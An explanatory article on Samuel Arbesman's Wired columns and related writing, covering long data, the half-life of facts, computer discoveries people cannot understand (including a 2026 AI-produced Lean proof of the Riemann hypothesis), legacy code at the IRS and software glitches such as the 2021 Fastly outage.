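# Samuel Arbesman's Wired columns on technology, complexity and knowledge

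## What did Samuel Arbesman write for Wired?

Samuel Arbesman, an American complexity scientist and writer, wrote for the technology magazine Wired in the early and middle 2010s. In Social Dimension, his blog in Wired's network of science blogs, he applied mathematics to subjects such as Lego sets and postal codes. He also wrote a handful of opinion pieces about how people handle data and knowledge. His first book, *The Half-Life of Facts*, came out in 2012, while he was writing for Wired. His second, *Overcomplicated*, came out in 2016 and is about technologies that even their makers no longer fully understand.

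This account relies on readers' descriptions of the columns from when they appeared, Arbesman's website and interviews, and essays he published elsewhere, because the Wired texts were not available. These sources are enough to date several columns and identify their subjects, but not to follow their arguments line by line.

### From biology to blogging

Arbesman grew up in Buffalo, earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and biology from Brandeis University in 2004 and completed a doctorate in computational biology at Cornell in 2008, according to Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre in Colorado. Computational biologists study living things with mathematical models and computer programs. Soon after arriving at Cornell, Arbesman found that he would rather use such models to study people, as he explained in Scientific American's *ScienceOnline2012 interview with Samuel Arbesman*,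 and his doctoral committee let him do so. He first wrote for a general audience with his adviser, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, in a piece on baseball hitting streaks for the New York Times.

A more typical piece of his research was about cities. Economic productivity and creative output grow faster than a city's population, a pattern researchers call superlinear scaling. If output grew as the 1.2 power of population, for instance, a city that doubled in size would produce about 2.3 times as much. Researchers had observed this pattern but had not explained it satisfactorily. In *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities*, Arbesman, Kleinberg and Strogatz (2008) offered a model based on networks of people. Arbesman also wrote on his blog about how quantities change as systems grow.

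From Cornell he went to Harvard Medical School as a research fellow. There he used network science, the study of connections between people or things, to research innovation, scientific discovery and prosocial behaviour, according to Human Nature Lab's *Samuel Arbesman*. He also began to write for the Ideas section of the Boston Globe, on topics such as how to name a scientific constant. In one short Globe essay he introduced his word "mesofact" for a fact that changes over years or decades. That essay grew into *The Half-Life of Facts*.

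Arbesman did not expect to fit well in a traditional university department. The Kauffman Foundation, a private foundation in Kansas City concerned with entrepreneurship, innovation and education, approached him as his Harvard fellowship ended, and he joined it as a senior scholar. He told Scientific American that his work there included spreading ideas and representing the foundation, which was "very supportive of my blogging at Wired". Having an employer that wanted him to reach the public may help explain why he moved so freely between subjects in Social Dimension.

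### What a complexity scientist studies

In FIRE's *So to Speak podcast transcript*, Arbesman defines complex systems as large systems with a huge number of interacting parts, such as molecules in a cell, people in a city or computers on the internet. The whole may show emergent behaviour, which nobody could predict by looking at the interactions one at a time. His examples are a beehive, which is hard to understand from a single bee, and a flock of birds. Complexity scientists also make the stronger claim that systems as different as these share similarities in how their parts interact, so a method that works on one may work on another.

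A little arithmetic shows why size matters so much. Suppose a house has five networked devices, and any one of them can affect any other. Each device has four possible partners. Five times four is twenty, but that counts every pair twice, so there are ten pairs. In general, n parts have n(n−1)/2 possible pairs:

- 5 parts have 10 pairs.
- 10 parts have 45 pairs.
- 100 parts have 4,950 pairs.

Doubling the number of devices from five to ten more than quadruples the pairs someone would have to check. Adding a 101st device creates 100 new pairs.

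The formula gives the maximum number of pairs that could interact. Most parts of most systems never touch each other, and engineers work hard to keep it that way. But larger groups matter too. Three parts can interact in a way that no two of them would alone, and ten parts can form 120 different groups of three. Even with a list of every pair, no one could tell from it what the whole system will do.

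### Social Dimension

Wired started its science blog network with what it called "superstar science bloggers", who had deep knowledge of their own fields. Adweek's *Wired.com Launches Science Blog Network* names seven of them, not including Arbesman. He probably joined later, although the seven were only a selection. He had written for Wired in some form by 2011, when *Lunch with Sam Arbesman*, a note by the design studio Fathom about a visit from him, listed it among his outlets.

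The earliest Social Dimension post with a firm date is about Lego. Williams College's course page *The Mathematics of LEGO Bricks* credits it to Arbesman and dates it January 6, 2012. The post discussed a 2002 paper in which the scientist Mark Changizi and two colleagues asked whether bigger systems use more kinds of parts or simply more of the same parts. The systems they studied included ant colonies, nervous systems, universities, electronic circuits and 389 Lego sets. SciTechDaily's *Mathematics and LEGO* (2012), published two days after the post, reports that the number of kinds rose with the total number of parts in every case.

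For Lego the rise followed a power law: the number of kinds of piece was proportional to the number of pieces raised to a fixed power. The power was less than one, so the growth was sublinear, the reverse of the pattern in cities. If the power were one half, for example, a set with four times as many pieces would have only twice as many kinds. Larger sets therefore use each kind more. Changizi's team suggested that this happens because new types of part are expensive, which makes it worthwhile to find new uses for the old ones.

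Changizi supplied the data and the explanation, and Arbesman presented them to Wired's readers. The two had talked about Lego, and in Discover's *How Did LEGO Become More About Limits Than Possibilities?*, Changizi remembers grumbling to Arbesman about his children's sets.

Arbesman did his own calculation for a post on American ZIP codes, which SciTechDaily's *The Fractal Dimension of the US ZIP Code System* (2012) described within a week of the Lego post. He started from pictures by Robert Kosara called ZIPScribbles. Kosara had plotted the location of every ZIP code and joined them in numerical order with straight lines, so that the pen scribbles its way through one region before it moves to the next. Arbesman wanted to know how thoroughly the scribble fills the map, and he used a standard method called box counting. It works like this:

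1. Lay a grid over the drawing and count the boxes that contain some of the line.
2. Make the boxes smaller and count again.
3. See how fast the count rises as the boxes shrink.

When the side of each box halves, a straight line needs about twice as many boxes, and a solid square needs four times as many. Mathematicians write these factors as 2¹ and 2² and call the exponent the dimension. A shape with an exponent between whole numbers has a fractal dimension. Arbesman got 1.78 for the ZIP code scribble, so it needs about 3.4 times as many boxes at each halving and is closer to a surface than to a line.

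The 1.78 can hold only over a middle range of box sizes, because a drawing made of a finite number of straight strokes looks like plain lines once the boxes are small enough. The lesson SciTechDaily draws from the calculation is more interesting, given what Arbesman wrote later. It is that engineered systems, once complex enough, can take on properties of something "a bit more organic". It is unclear whether Arbesman drew that lesson himself or SciTechDaily added it, but he adopted the idea at some point. His website lists an essay for the Harvard Business Review titled "Why Technologists Should Think Like Biologists".

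Arbesman also wrote lighter posts. *How to quantify all aspects of society*, an April 2012 post on the community weblog MetaFilter, describes Social Dimension as a column about "hapax legomena, fundamental laws of cooking, superheroes' family trees, and the like". Hapax legomena are words that occur only once in a text. The MetaFilter post does not report what Arbesman said about them or about cooking.

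Arbesman's work on superheroes is better documented. Stuff Smart People Like's *How inbred are superheroes?* (2012) describes how he analysed the family tree of the X-Men, the comic-book mutants, as a social network. The blogger had expected plenty of inbreeding, but Arbesman found almost none, in sharp contrast to the pharaohs of ancient Egypt. Stuff Smart People Like does not mention Wired, so this analysis is probably, though not certainly, the one in the post on MetaFilter's list. Fathom had already mentioned superheroes' social networks as one of his subjects in 2011, so he may have written about them more than once.

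### The opinion pieces, and the columns nobody names

Arbesman made recommendations in two Wired pieces, which sets them apart from the blog. In the first, he argued for "long data", his name for datasets that span very long stretches of history. It appeared on January 30, 2013, according to Election Academy's *"Long Data" vs. "Big Data" in Elections*, a University of Minnesota post from the next day. SogetiLabs, a company blog, called it an "opinion piece" about a week later. In the second, he argued for the return of the polymath, a person well versed in many fields. Arbesman lists it, undated, under Wired Opinion as "Let's Bring The Polymath–and the Dabblers–Back".

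Wired itself may not have clearly separated blog posts from opinion pieces. Altmetric lists what looks like the same column in the feed of Wired's science blogs, under a different headline, *The Scientific Revolution Killed the Polymath*. The page gives neither author nor date, so it is weak evidence, and Arbesman's own label seems more reliable.

The pieces that outside sources or Arbesman's website identify, with the best dates for them, are these:

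| Subject | Where it ran | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of pieces in Lego sets | Social Dimension | January 6, 2012 | Williams College; SciTechDaily |
| Fractal dimension of ZIP codes | Social Dimension | By January 12, 2012 | SciTechDaily |
| X-Men family tree | Probably Social Dimension | By January 18, 2012 | Stuff Smart People Like; MetaFilter |
| Words that occur once; laws of cooking | Social Dimension | By April 10, 2012 | MetaFilter |
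| Long data | Opinion | About January 30, 2013 | Election Academy; SogetiLabs |
| Polymaths and dabblers | Opinion | No date | Arbesman |

These posts are surely a fraction of what he wrote. Three of them appeared within about two weeks in January 2012, and if he kept up a similar pace, he must have written dozens more.

It is also unclear when he stopped. In September 2014, a biography in *Sam Arbesman, Complex Systems Scientist* (Eschrich, 2014) still directed readers to Social Dimension, but the blog may no longer have been active. By July 2016, Arbesman had become scientist in residence at Lux Capital, a venture capital firm, and in a public question-and-answer session, *Science AMA Series* (Arbesman, 2016), he described himself as "previously a contributing writer" at Wired. He has since written for Wired about old computer magazines and the programming language Perl.

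The most important gap in the list is on complicated technology. RealClearBooks' *Technology is Too Complicated* (2016), a review of *Overcomplicated*, says that Arbesman had been writing about the book's subject "for years" at Aeon, Wired and Nautilus, but it names no Wired column. The Aeon and Nautilus essays are on his website. In one, he complains that easy-to-use computers have made people forget how to create, and in the other he compares the mess in software with the mess in the genome. The website has no Wired piece on a similar theme from before the book, but it offers only a selection of his writing, so the reviewer may well be right.

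No source identifies a Wired column specifically about glitches or infrastructure. Arbesman wrote about these subjects elsewhere, in "In Praise of Glitches" for his newsletter, Cabinet of Wonders, and "What the Microsoft Outage Reveals" for The Atlantic, both published after *Overcomplicated*. His essay on whether computers will make scientific discoveries that people cannot understand ran in Slate, not Wired, in February 2013, within weeks of his long data column.

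## What did he argue about data, knowledge and computers?

In early 2013 "big data" was a business buzzword, and Arbesman thought its enthusiasts were forgetting about time. Wired titled his column "Stop Hyping Big Data and Start Paying Attention to Long Data", according to *PolySpot Utilizes Data from both Past and Present to Offer Insights* (2013), a post about a software company. Less than a month later, he wrote a Slate essay about a different limit, that of human understanding. *The Half-Life of Facts*, from the year before, is relevant to both.

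### Long data

Arbesman complained that a dataset can be enormous and still cover only a short period. He gave the example of mobile phone records in Chief Learning Officer's *Taking the Long View*, an interview for human resources managers. Researchers use these records to study how people move and interact, but the records usually cover days, weeks or months, or with luck a year or two.

Long data, in the column's strict sense, should run from the dawn of civilization to the present. Arbesman's example was the economist Michael Kremer's work on world population from one million BC to 1990. Kremer tested the idea that more people produce more inventions, which in turn allow more people to live. If that is right, population growth should speed up as population rises, and for most of history it did. Someone who looked only at the decades after 1970, when growth was slowing, would conclude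 the opposite.

The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, quotes Arbesman as saying that this matters even to people who care only about the present, because many of the things that affect them changed slowly, over a lifetime or many generations. People tend to miss such changes because of what he calls shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation takes the world it was born into as normal and measures change from there.

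Suppose the number of fish in a bay falls by 1 percent a year. Over five years the stock falls by about 5 percent, which a couple of good seasons could hide. Someone who fishes there for thirty years sees a fall of 26 percent. After 120 years the stock is down by 70 percent, but nobody alive has seen the whole fall.

Longer records also give more precise estimates of steady trends. If n observations are spread evenly over T years, each with a random error of typical size σ, the uncertainty in the estimated yearly change is roughly σ√12 / (T√n). Making the record ten times longer with the same number of observations cuts the uncertainty to a tenth. Without a longer record, the same improvement would take a hundred times as many observations. A long dataset can therefore be useful even with few entries, and Arbesman told Chief Learning Officer that some long datasets "are not particularly big".

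Old observations are usually worse than new ones, which weakens the argument. By the same formula, a record ten times longer has no advantage if its σ is also ten times larger. The formula also assumes that the method of measurement stayed the same. A census that counted taxpayers in one century and everyone in the next would show a population boom that never happened. Kremer's earliest figures can only be estimates, because nobody counted populations at the time.

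Pantheon, another group's dataset of historical figures, had a version of this problem. Two critics, Marcus and Davis, wrote that it "suggests a misleading degree of scientific precision". One of its makers replied in Scientific American that its documentation describes it as incomplete "by construction" and as reflecting the historical figures in Wikipedia's various languages as of May 2013. That is a fair reply, but it also means that the dataset, which covers centuries of history, partly reflects what Wikipedia's editors had written by then.

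People who took up the column's idea soon ran into a shortage of old records. Election Academy noted that American elections, at a little over 220 years old, were too young to meet Arbesman's definition. It still called for more history in arguments about election policy, which tend to run from one election to the next. Most of the data did not exist, even for recent elections, so it mainly recommended starting to collect them.

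Katerberg, a historian, welcomed long data in *Big Data and Big History* as a chance for his profession to give policymakers a longer view of subjects such as urbanization and health. Historians also have practice in judging which old sources to trust, a skill that anyone building a long dataset will need.

Arbesman suggested that businesses ask how new technology had changed the way companies hire and keep people. Managers could look, for example, at what happened to buggy-whip makers when cars arrived. He advised them to find a good question before gathering data, because the right dataset would often then "appear". This is sensible advice for a company planning next year's records, but it helps less with historical questions, because nobody can collect data that firms didn't record at the time.

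Arbesman wrote about the hype around big data again in *Five myths about big data*, for the Washington Post. The first myth he listed was that big data had a clear definition. IBM's definition used four Vs (volume, variety, velocity and veracity), none of which covers how far back the data go.

### Facts that change slowly

Arbesman was interested in slow change well before the column. In *Warning*, a Boston Globe essay, Arbesman (2010) wrote that people usually think of facts as either fixed, such as the height of Mount Everest, or constantly changing, such as the temperature. Mesofacts fall in between, changing slowly enough that people learn them once and treat them as permanent. In 1997, Arbesman noted, 4 percent of the world's people used mobile phones, and ten years later nearly half did. Someone who studied chemistry in 1970 and never looked again would have missed twelve new elements.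 This is much the same mistake as a shifting baseline, since in both cases people take the first version they met as normal.

As Fathom pointed out, a mesofact can go out of date because the world changed or because the evidence did. The difference matters for long data because each kind of change needs a different record. A long enough series would show the rise in the number of phone users. Scientists learned only in the late twentieth century that many dinosaurs had feathers, and to study that kind of change you need a record of what scientists believed and when.

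*The Half-Life of Facts* is about this second kind of record. It compares facts to uranium atoms, as Gardner explains in *There Are No Eternal Facts*. Nobody can predict when a single atom will decay, but half of any sizeable lump decays in 704 million years. Arbesman argues that the facts in a field also go out of date at a predictable overall rate, even though nobody knows which will go next. Gardner gives a half-life of about 13 years for a physics textbook and a bit over nine for an economics textbook. If the comparison held exactly, a quarter of the physics would still be current after 26 years and an eighth after 39.

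The comparison between facts and radioactive atoms probably does not hold exactly. Uranium atoms decay independently, whereas one discovery can overturn many facts together. Researchers also often estimate the half-lives of facts from citations, and scientists may stop citing a result because it is wrong, because something more useful has replaced it, or because everyone knows it. The numbers are better evidence that fields change at different speeds than that half of physics turns out to be false every 13 years.

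In Farnam Street's *Samuel Arbesman, Interview No. 1*, Arbesman said that schools should spend less effort on memorization and more on teaching students how to learn, and that other professions should copy the continuing education that doctors receive. He had already complained in the Globe that schools treat children as "little generalists" and then push them to specialize.

That complaint is the closest his other writing comes to the polymath column, which drew far less comment than the one on long data. No commentator set out the polymath column's argument, but Arbesman told Farnam Street that he valued people who cross fields because a group with varied backgrounds needs someone who can translate between them, even "at the level of jargon".

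### Discoveries that nobody understands

Even a polymath can read only a tiny part of the scientific literature. In Slate's *Explain It to Me Again, Computer* (2013), Arbesman asked what happens when computers make some of the discoveries. He imagined two papers, one showing that A implies B and the other that B implies C. Nobody has read both, so nobody knows that A implies C until a program combines them. A million papers make about 500 billion pairs, so people are bound to miss some connections. But once a program has found one, anyone in the field can understand it.

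Many real papers report only that two things tend to occur together. A can be correlated with B, and B with C, even when A and C are unrelated. A program that joins such papers therefore produces suggestions for someone to test.

In Slate, Arbesman then took up the harder case, in which people see the answer and still do not understand it. He began with differential equations, which describe how things change and often have no solution that anyone could write as a formula. This is his weakest example, because physicists understand gravity well and can compute the paths of three bodies pulling on each other, even though nobody has a general formula for them.

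A better example is Eureqa, a program that searches data for equations that fit. It keeps the best candidates, then alters and recombines them until they fit better. Arbesman wrote that it had rediscovered fundamental laws of physics, but had also found explanatory equations that "no one really understands". *When Computers Outsmart Us*, a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog The Dish, highlighted this passage. People can read such an equation and put numbers into it, but they don't know why the world should follow it, so it is hard to tell whether it is a law or fits the data by chance.

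He also pointed to computer proofs that mathematicians know are correct but that no one person understands in full. Steven Strogatz, his former adviser, had called the prospect of more such results the "end of insight". On this view, the few centuries since the Scientific Revolution, when people could explain what they discovered, may have been a lucky period.

Arbesman was not very troubled by this. He wrote that people could still use results they did not understand, and could try to make more readable versions of computer proofs. If that failed, they could feel *naches*, a Yiddish word for the pride parents take in their children's success.

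By 2016 Arbesman had a more practical answer. He said in his public question-and-answer session that scientists would have to get comfortable with "some sort of machine-human partnership" and sometimes settle for a "reduced understanding". Scientists had always used instruments, he said, and these programs were another type, "even if they certainly feel different". He also said that people can understand only part of a system and still improve it, run into something unexpected and learn from that.

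This leaves open how much understanding is enough. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) use a test from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognize "without performing exact calculations". The discovery that A implies C should pass, since a scientist can see at once what follows from it, but an equation fails if you can't learn anything from it until you put the numbers in.

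Krenn has seen computers produce both kinds of result. In 2017 his group worked out a new way to entangle photons from a design that its program had found. The group later built Theseus, a program that draws its solutions as simplified graphs, which physicists can usually understand immediately. But when Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design gravitational wave detectors, they got more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive than existing plans. They could calculate that the designs worked, but after half a year of analysis they still didn't understand why. Krenn and Champion propose building a "Teacher AI" that would explain such results and set exercises to check that people had understood them.

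Carter, in *The Legibility Problem*, doubts that the partnership between people and computers will last. In a 2005 chess tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers. By 2017 the program AlphaZero was so strong that a human partner added nothing. Carter expects something similar in science, though he admits that chess has fixed rules and science does not. He agrees with Arbesman that understanding comes in degrees. Doctors have prescribed metformin for decades without fully knowing how it works, but they had evidence from animal studies and clinical trials. Future discoveries may come without that history, and there may be too many for anyone to sort through, so Carter wants software to translate them.

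Translation may not be enough if scientists get out of practice. Georgescu argues in *Science Needs Scientists* that a theory is intelligible only to people with the skills to use it, and that they get those skills by doing research. The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh similarly worried in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians could lose direct experience of understanding. If so, the partnership Arbesman hoped for could gradually weaken the human contribution to it.

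### A proof of 17 million lines

In November 2026 mathematicians got an extreme example of a correct proof that nobody understood. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is about where the zeta function equals zero and therefore how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. He said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that figure was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real figure at 60,000.

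The checking took about a day. As the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, volunteers had to establish four things:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is that statement, and not an altered one.
4. Independent checking programs accept the proof, so it does not rely on a bug in Lean.

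It passed on all four. None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the mathematician Maksym Radziwill objects that "why?" is the real question in mathematics and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". De Toffoli and Duede say in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs are special because a person can, in principle, check one without trusting anybody. Many people have rerun the computer checks, but doing so means trusting the checking programs.

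The proof also blurs the distinction Arbesman drew in Slate between connections people had missed and results they could not grasp. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. It is therefore largely A implies B and B implies C, repeated on an enormous scale. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the main theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations in the code. A mathematician could probably follow almost any one of these without understanding how the whole argument works.

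Mathematicians are now trying to write a version that people can read, as Arbesman recommended in 2013. Within two days Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, an arrangement close to the partnership Arbesman described. The draft relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which followed on December 2, gives a much shorter derivation but also omits the proof of a bound it needs.

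## Why did he think technology had outgrown understanding, and what do glitches show?

In 2014 Arbesman argued in the online magazine Aeon that people no longer completely understand many of the systems they built and rely on every day. A bug in a video game is intriguing, he wrote, but people should worry when "the very infrastructure of our society" surprises them.

He returned to the subject in April 2015 in a guest post, The Hedgehog Review's *79 Theses on Technology*. In his public question session in July 2016, he went through the reasons he thought technology had outgrown understanding.

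### How makers lose track of what they make

Someone in that session asked how anybody could develop a technology that nobody understood. Arbesman replied that most technologies are not the work of one person at one time. Engineers specialize, and each knows one component. This works because of abstraction, which hides a component's inner details so that others can use it without knowing them. A programmer who wants to show a map on a phone can get the phone's location without knowing how satellites help determine it.

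Arbesman called abstraction one of the most important ideas in engineering, but problems arise when components are less separate than they look. An engineer may then need to know about something that seems unrelated to the job, and nobody has time to learn every other specialty.

Arbesman gave the example of cars that run on millions of lines of "spaghetti code", a programmers' term for code with tangled connections. He linked to Philip Koopman's *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014). Koopman, a computer engineer, discloses in it that he had testified for the plaintiffs in litigation over cars that sped up unexpectedly. *Toyota Unintended Acceleration and the Big Bowl of “Spaghetti” Code*, by Safety Research & Strategies, lists many faults, including thousands of global variables, which are values that any part of a program can read or change. If one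 is wrong, the mistake could be in any part that writes to it, so an engineer can't find the mistake by reading one component. Michael Barr, another expert who testified, spent more than 20 months reviewing the code.

Toyota is an awkward example, though, because programmers have long known to limit global variables. The case may be better evidence of poor engineering than of any limit on human understanding. Arbesman himself said that when such cars crash, people can point to the complexity but are "unsure of the details".

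The other main cause he gave was the age of the systems. Engineers rarely start from scratch, so systems accumulate legacy code, old software that is still in use, often after the people who understood it have left and, he noted, may even have died.

Engineers add much of a system's complexity for good reason. A self-driving car is safer if it can cope with every kind of weather and with what Arbesman called "pedestrian weirdness", and each of these exceptions needs more code. He said on the podcast Rationally Speaking, in remarks that a software tester collected in *It's Complicated*, that the world is messy, so a system that deals with it well often has to be about as messy. If he's right, engineers can't remove all the complexity, because the system needs some of it to work.

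Arbesman added that the parts of large systems interact nonlinearly, which means that effects are out of proportion to their causes. A queue is a simple case. Suppose a program can handle 100 requests a second on average, and requests arrive at random. In the standard textbook model, a request spends an average of 1/(100 − a) seconds in the system, where a is the number that arrive each second:

- At 50 requests a second, it takes 0.02 seconds.
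- At 90, it takes 0.1 seconds.
- At 99, it takes a full second.

Going from 90 to 99 requests, a 10 percent rise, makes the delay ten times as long. Engineers know the formula for this delay well, but they have nothing as simple for hundreds of different programs that wait for one another. Arbesman expected people's failure to understand trading algorithms to become apparent through events like the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

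Machine learning systems are even harder to understand, because no engineer writes the solution. Instead, a program adjusts a huge number of internal values until its output is good enough. Arbesman said on the podcast that people may understand the learning procedure quite well, and could in theory step through the finished system piece by piece, but "effectively there's no way to really understand what's going on". An ordinary program at least began with a design that made sense to somebody, while a machine learning system may never have had one. He still favoured such methods because they can find solutions that people would never think of, but he noted that a solution people understand is easier to debug.

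### Sixty years of tax accounts

As an example of legacy code, Arbesman pointed to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, which was still using systems from the 1960s. The most important is the Individual Master File, the authoritative record of people's tax accounts. Virtually all other IRS applications depend on it directly or indirectly, according to *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025), a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

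The causes he gives could combine there if, for example, Congress created a new tax credit and a programmer had to add it to the master file.

1. The programmer knows the file's old code, but not the separate program that picks returns for audit. That is specialization.
2. Normally this doesn't matter, because the audit program needs only the file's output. That is abstraction.
3. Decades ago, however, somebody wrote the audit program to treat one blank field as a sign that a taxpayer had claimed no credits. The new credit goes in a different field and leaves the old one blank, so the abstraction breaks down.
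4. Whoever chose that shortcut retired long ago and left no note. That is legacy code.
5. The audit program flags everyone who claimed the new credit. The flags hold up their refunds, and the people waiting flood the phone lines. One blank field has had an effect far out of proportion to its size.

Neither program has a mistake in it that its own specialist would notice. The mistake is in an assumption that connects them.

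The actual file has many of these features. GAO found in 2021 that the file still used assembly language, which is close to a processor's own instructions, and COBOL, a business language from around 1960. GAO had warned in an earlier audit that too few staff had the critical skills the IRS's old systems required. The IRS began to replace the file in 2009. By September 2024 it had spent $2 billion and planned to finish in fiscal year 2028. In March 2025 it paused its modernization programs to reconsider its priorities.

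Not all of this delay is evidence for Arbesman's view. GAO's *Information Technology* records that when the IRS suspended two essential parts of the replacement a few years earlier, officials said they were moving staff to more urgent work. The old file also works well enough for the agency to collect more than $4.9 trillion a year. But a lack of money and attention alone does not easily explain why one milestone slipped by nine years, from 2014 to 2023.

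The agency has since lost many of the people who might know where the hidden assumptions are. Its IT staff shrank by 31 percent between January and December 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* (2026). It put a new processing engine for the master file into use that year, though more work remained. Its leaders want AI to convert old code into modern languages. One employee complained in April 2026 that the staff didn't yet have the right tools, though that could change quickly.

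After a perfect conversion, the agency would no longer need people who can read the old languages, but someone, or some program, would still have to work out what each rule was for. A faithful translation of the invented audit program would still treat the blank field as a sign of no credits, and nobody at the agency would have written the new code.

### What a glitch can prove

A misunderstanding like the one in the audit program can go unnoticed for decades. In the July 2016 session, Arbesman said that people "only discover this failure to understand when a bug arises", because the bug exposes the gap between how they thought something worked and how it does. He used almost the same words in a newsletter essay written after June 2021. *In Praise of Glitches* describes glitches as "windows into our technologies".

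The logic is sound as far as it goes. If people think they know how a system works and it doesn't do what they expect, at least one of their beliefs about it is wrong. They learn much less from a day without trouble, because many mistaken beliefs would also lead them to expect one.

His newsletter example was the June 8, 2021 outage at Fastly, a company that stores copies of web pages and delivers them quickly to readers. The outage took down many large websites. Rockwell gives the company's account in *Summary of June 8 outage*. On May 12, Fastly began installing new software with a bug that only a particular customer configuration, in particular circumstances, could trigger. No customer met those conditions until June 8, when one made a valid change to its settings and 85 percent of Fastly's network began to return errors.

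Testers can miss a bug like this because there can be too many combinations of settings to try. A service with 40 on/off settings has 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about 13 days to get through them. With 60 settings, it would need more than 36,000 years. Testers therefore concentrate on the cases they can think of. Arbesman said on the podcast that complexity scientists call the resulting system "robust yet fragile", meaning that it copes with a huge range of problems its engineers anticipated but breaks on one they didn't.

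Arbesman drew a milder lesson from the Fastly outage, that it taught internet users the company existed. This was an ordinary gap in knowledge, since Fastly's engineers and customers knew what the company did and anyone else could have looked it up. The dormant bug is better evidence for his thesis because the experts were wrong about their own system.

Fastly's monitoring detected the disruption within a minute, and engineers identified the customer's configuration 40 minutes after the trouble began. Nine minutes later 95 percent of the network was working normally, and that evening the company started to install a permanent fix. Rockwell said "we should have anticipated it" rather than blaming complexity. The outage therefore supports the claim that engineers can't foresee everything a large system will do, but it counts against the stronger claim that they can't understand afterward what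 the system did.

The same is true of the discovery Arbesman most liked to describe. In the late 1980s the writer Clifford Pickover was drawing Julia sets, intricate shapes made by applying one formula repeatedly. He made a programming error and got pictures that looked like protozoa. In *Happy Accidents*, an earlier newsletter essay, Arbesman took this as a sign that accidents are a good way to explore mathematics. He had also written a program that made random changes to programs that draw pictures, hoping to find new pictures.

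The error was tiny. To draw such a picture, a program starts with a complex number z, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and repeatedly replaces it with a new value, such as z³ + c, where c is fixed. It then colours the starting point according to whether the values stay small or grow without limit. Pickover had added a test of the size of the two parts, and according to CodeProject, he confused the operators AND and OR. Suppose the limit is 10 and z has reached 50 + 3i. This value fails the test if the real part AND the imaginary part must be below 10, but passes if one part OR the other must be, because 3 is below 10. The OR test lets in extra points, which form the spikes and hairs that make the shapes look alive.

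Pickover's program was short, and anyone who knows what AND and OR mean can follow the mistake. Wolfram writes in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* that bugs occur "even in very simple programs". A glitch therefore proves that somebody's expectation was wrong, but not that the system is too complex to understand. To show that a system is too complex, Arbesman would need glitches that experts still can't explain after a serious attempt, and he would be most likely to find them in machine learning.

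People also have to recognize a glitch before they can learn from it. Arbesman's guest post for The Hedgehog Review retells a story about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. During a match, it made a move that some of the experts watching thought was weak and others suspected was a subtle strategy. Its programmers eventually found that a bug had stopped it from playing the move it had calculated to be best.

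Arbesman still wrote in *In Praise of Glitches* that "technological failures can be dire and these should be rooted out", and he reserved his affection for those that do little harm. He had made the same distinction in Aeon in 2014, between a bug in a video game and unexpected behavior in infrastructure. But the same bug may be harmless or serious depending on what the software is for. The mix-up of AND and OR that produced pretty pictures for Pickover could be lethal in a medical device.

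### Old news to programmers

When the Aeon essay came out, one information technology worker was surprised that anyone found its argument surprising. For decades, he said, no single person had understood a complex computer system, and anyone who has debugged even a fairly simple program knows the uneasy feeling of seeing it work without quite knowing why. Arbesman had apparently named the railroad as the first system too complex for people to understand, but the worker thought that long before railroads, no one could fully understand markets or farms.

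He was right about the history. Eurozine quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who died in 2008, as saying that no individual can fully grasp any large system. Arbesman's book gives an example from 1977, when a visitor to a particle accelerator in Strasbourg asked whether anyone understood the whole machine and was told that "no one understands this machine completely".

Arbesman (2016) argues in *Tech's Not Our God. Or Our Devil*, an excerpt from the book, that computers have nevertheless brought a "tipping point". A single program can have millions of lines, and programs now run inside cars, phones and financial markets. This is a good reason to worry more than people did in 1977, when a fault in the accelerator would mainly have troubled physicists. Clearly more now depends on systems that no one person fully understands. That is enough to support his argument, though it doesn't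 show that people understood their technology until recently.

The 2015 guest post also seems to conflict with the book. Arbesman complained in the post that people find technology "far more inscrutable than it really is". He remembered learning in a college course how programs play board games and feeling a kind of sadness, because the methods were sophisticated but fairly mundane. A year later he told readers that even experts can't fully understand what they build. Both can be true, since each algorithm may be easy enough to follow even if thousands of them together are not. Still, someone who read only the book could come away with the same awe of technology that Arbesman was trying to dispel in the guest post.

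He thought that people who lose touch with how software works tend to fear it, worship it or sneer at it. Someone who mocks an odd delivery route, for example, may not want to admit that they don't know how the program chose it. He partly blamed the makers, many of whom hide the workings behind layers of complexity and want users to be impressed. He recommended "intellectual humility" and ways for ordinary users to look inside.

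Arbesman thought understanding comes in degrees, so people could be humble about technology and still try to understand it. In the 2016 session he recommended simulations, which let people see how a system behaves and where its limits are without knowing every detail. Someone else asked him how to help an 88-year-old grandfather who was struggling with a computer and a tablet. Arbesman suggested starting with one or two apps and making it clear that it was fine to get lost or make mistakes.

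## How far did the columns anticipate "Overcomplicated"?

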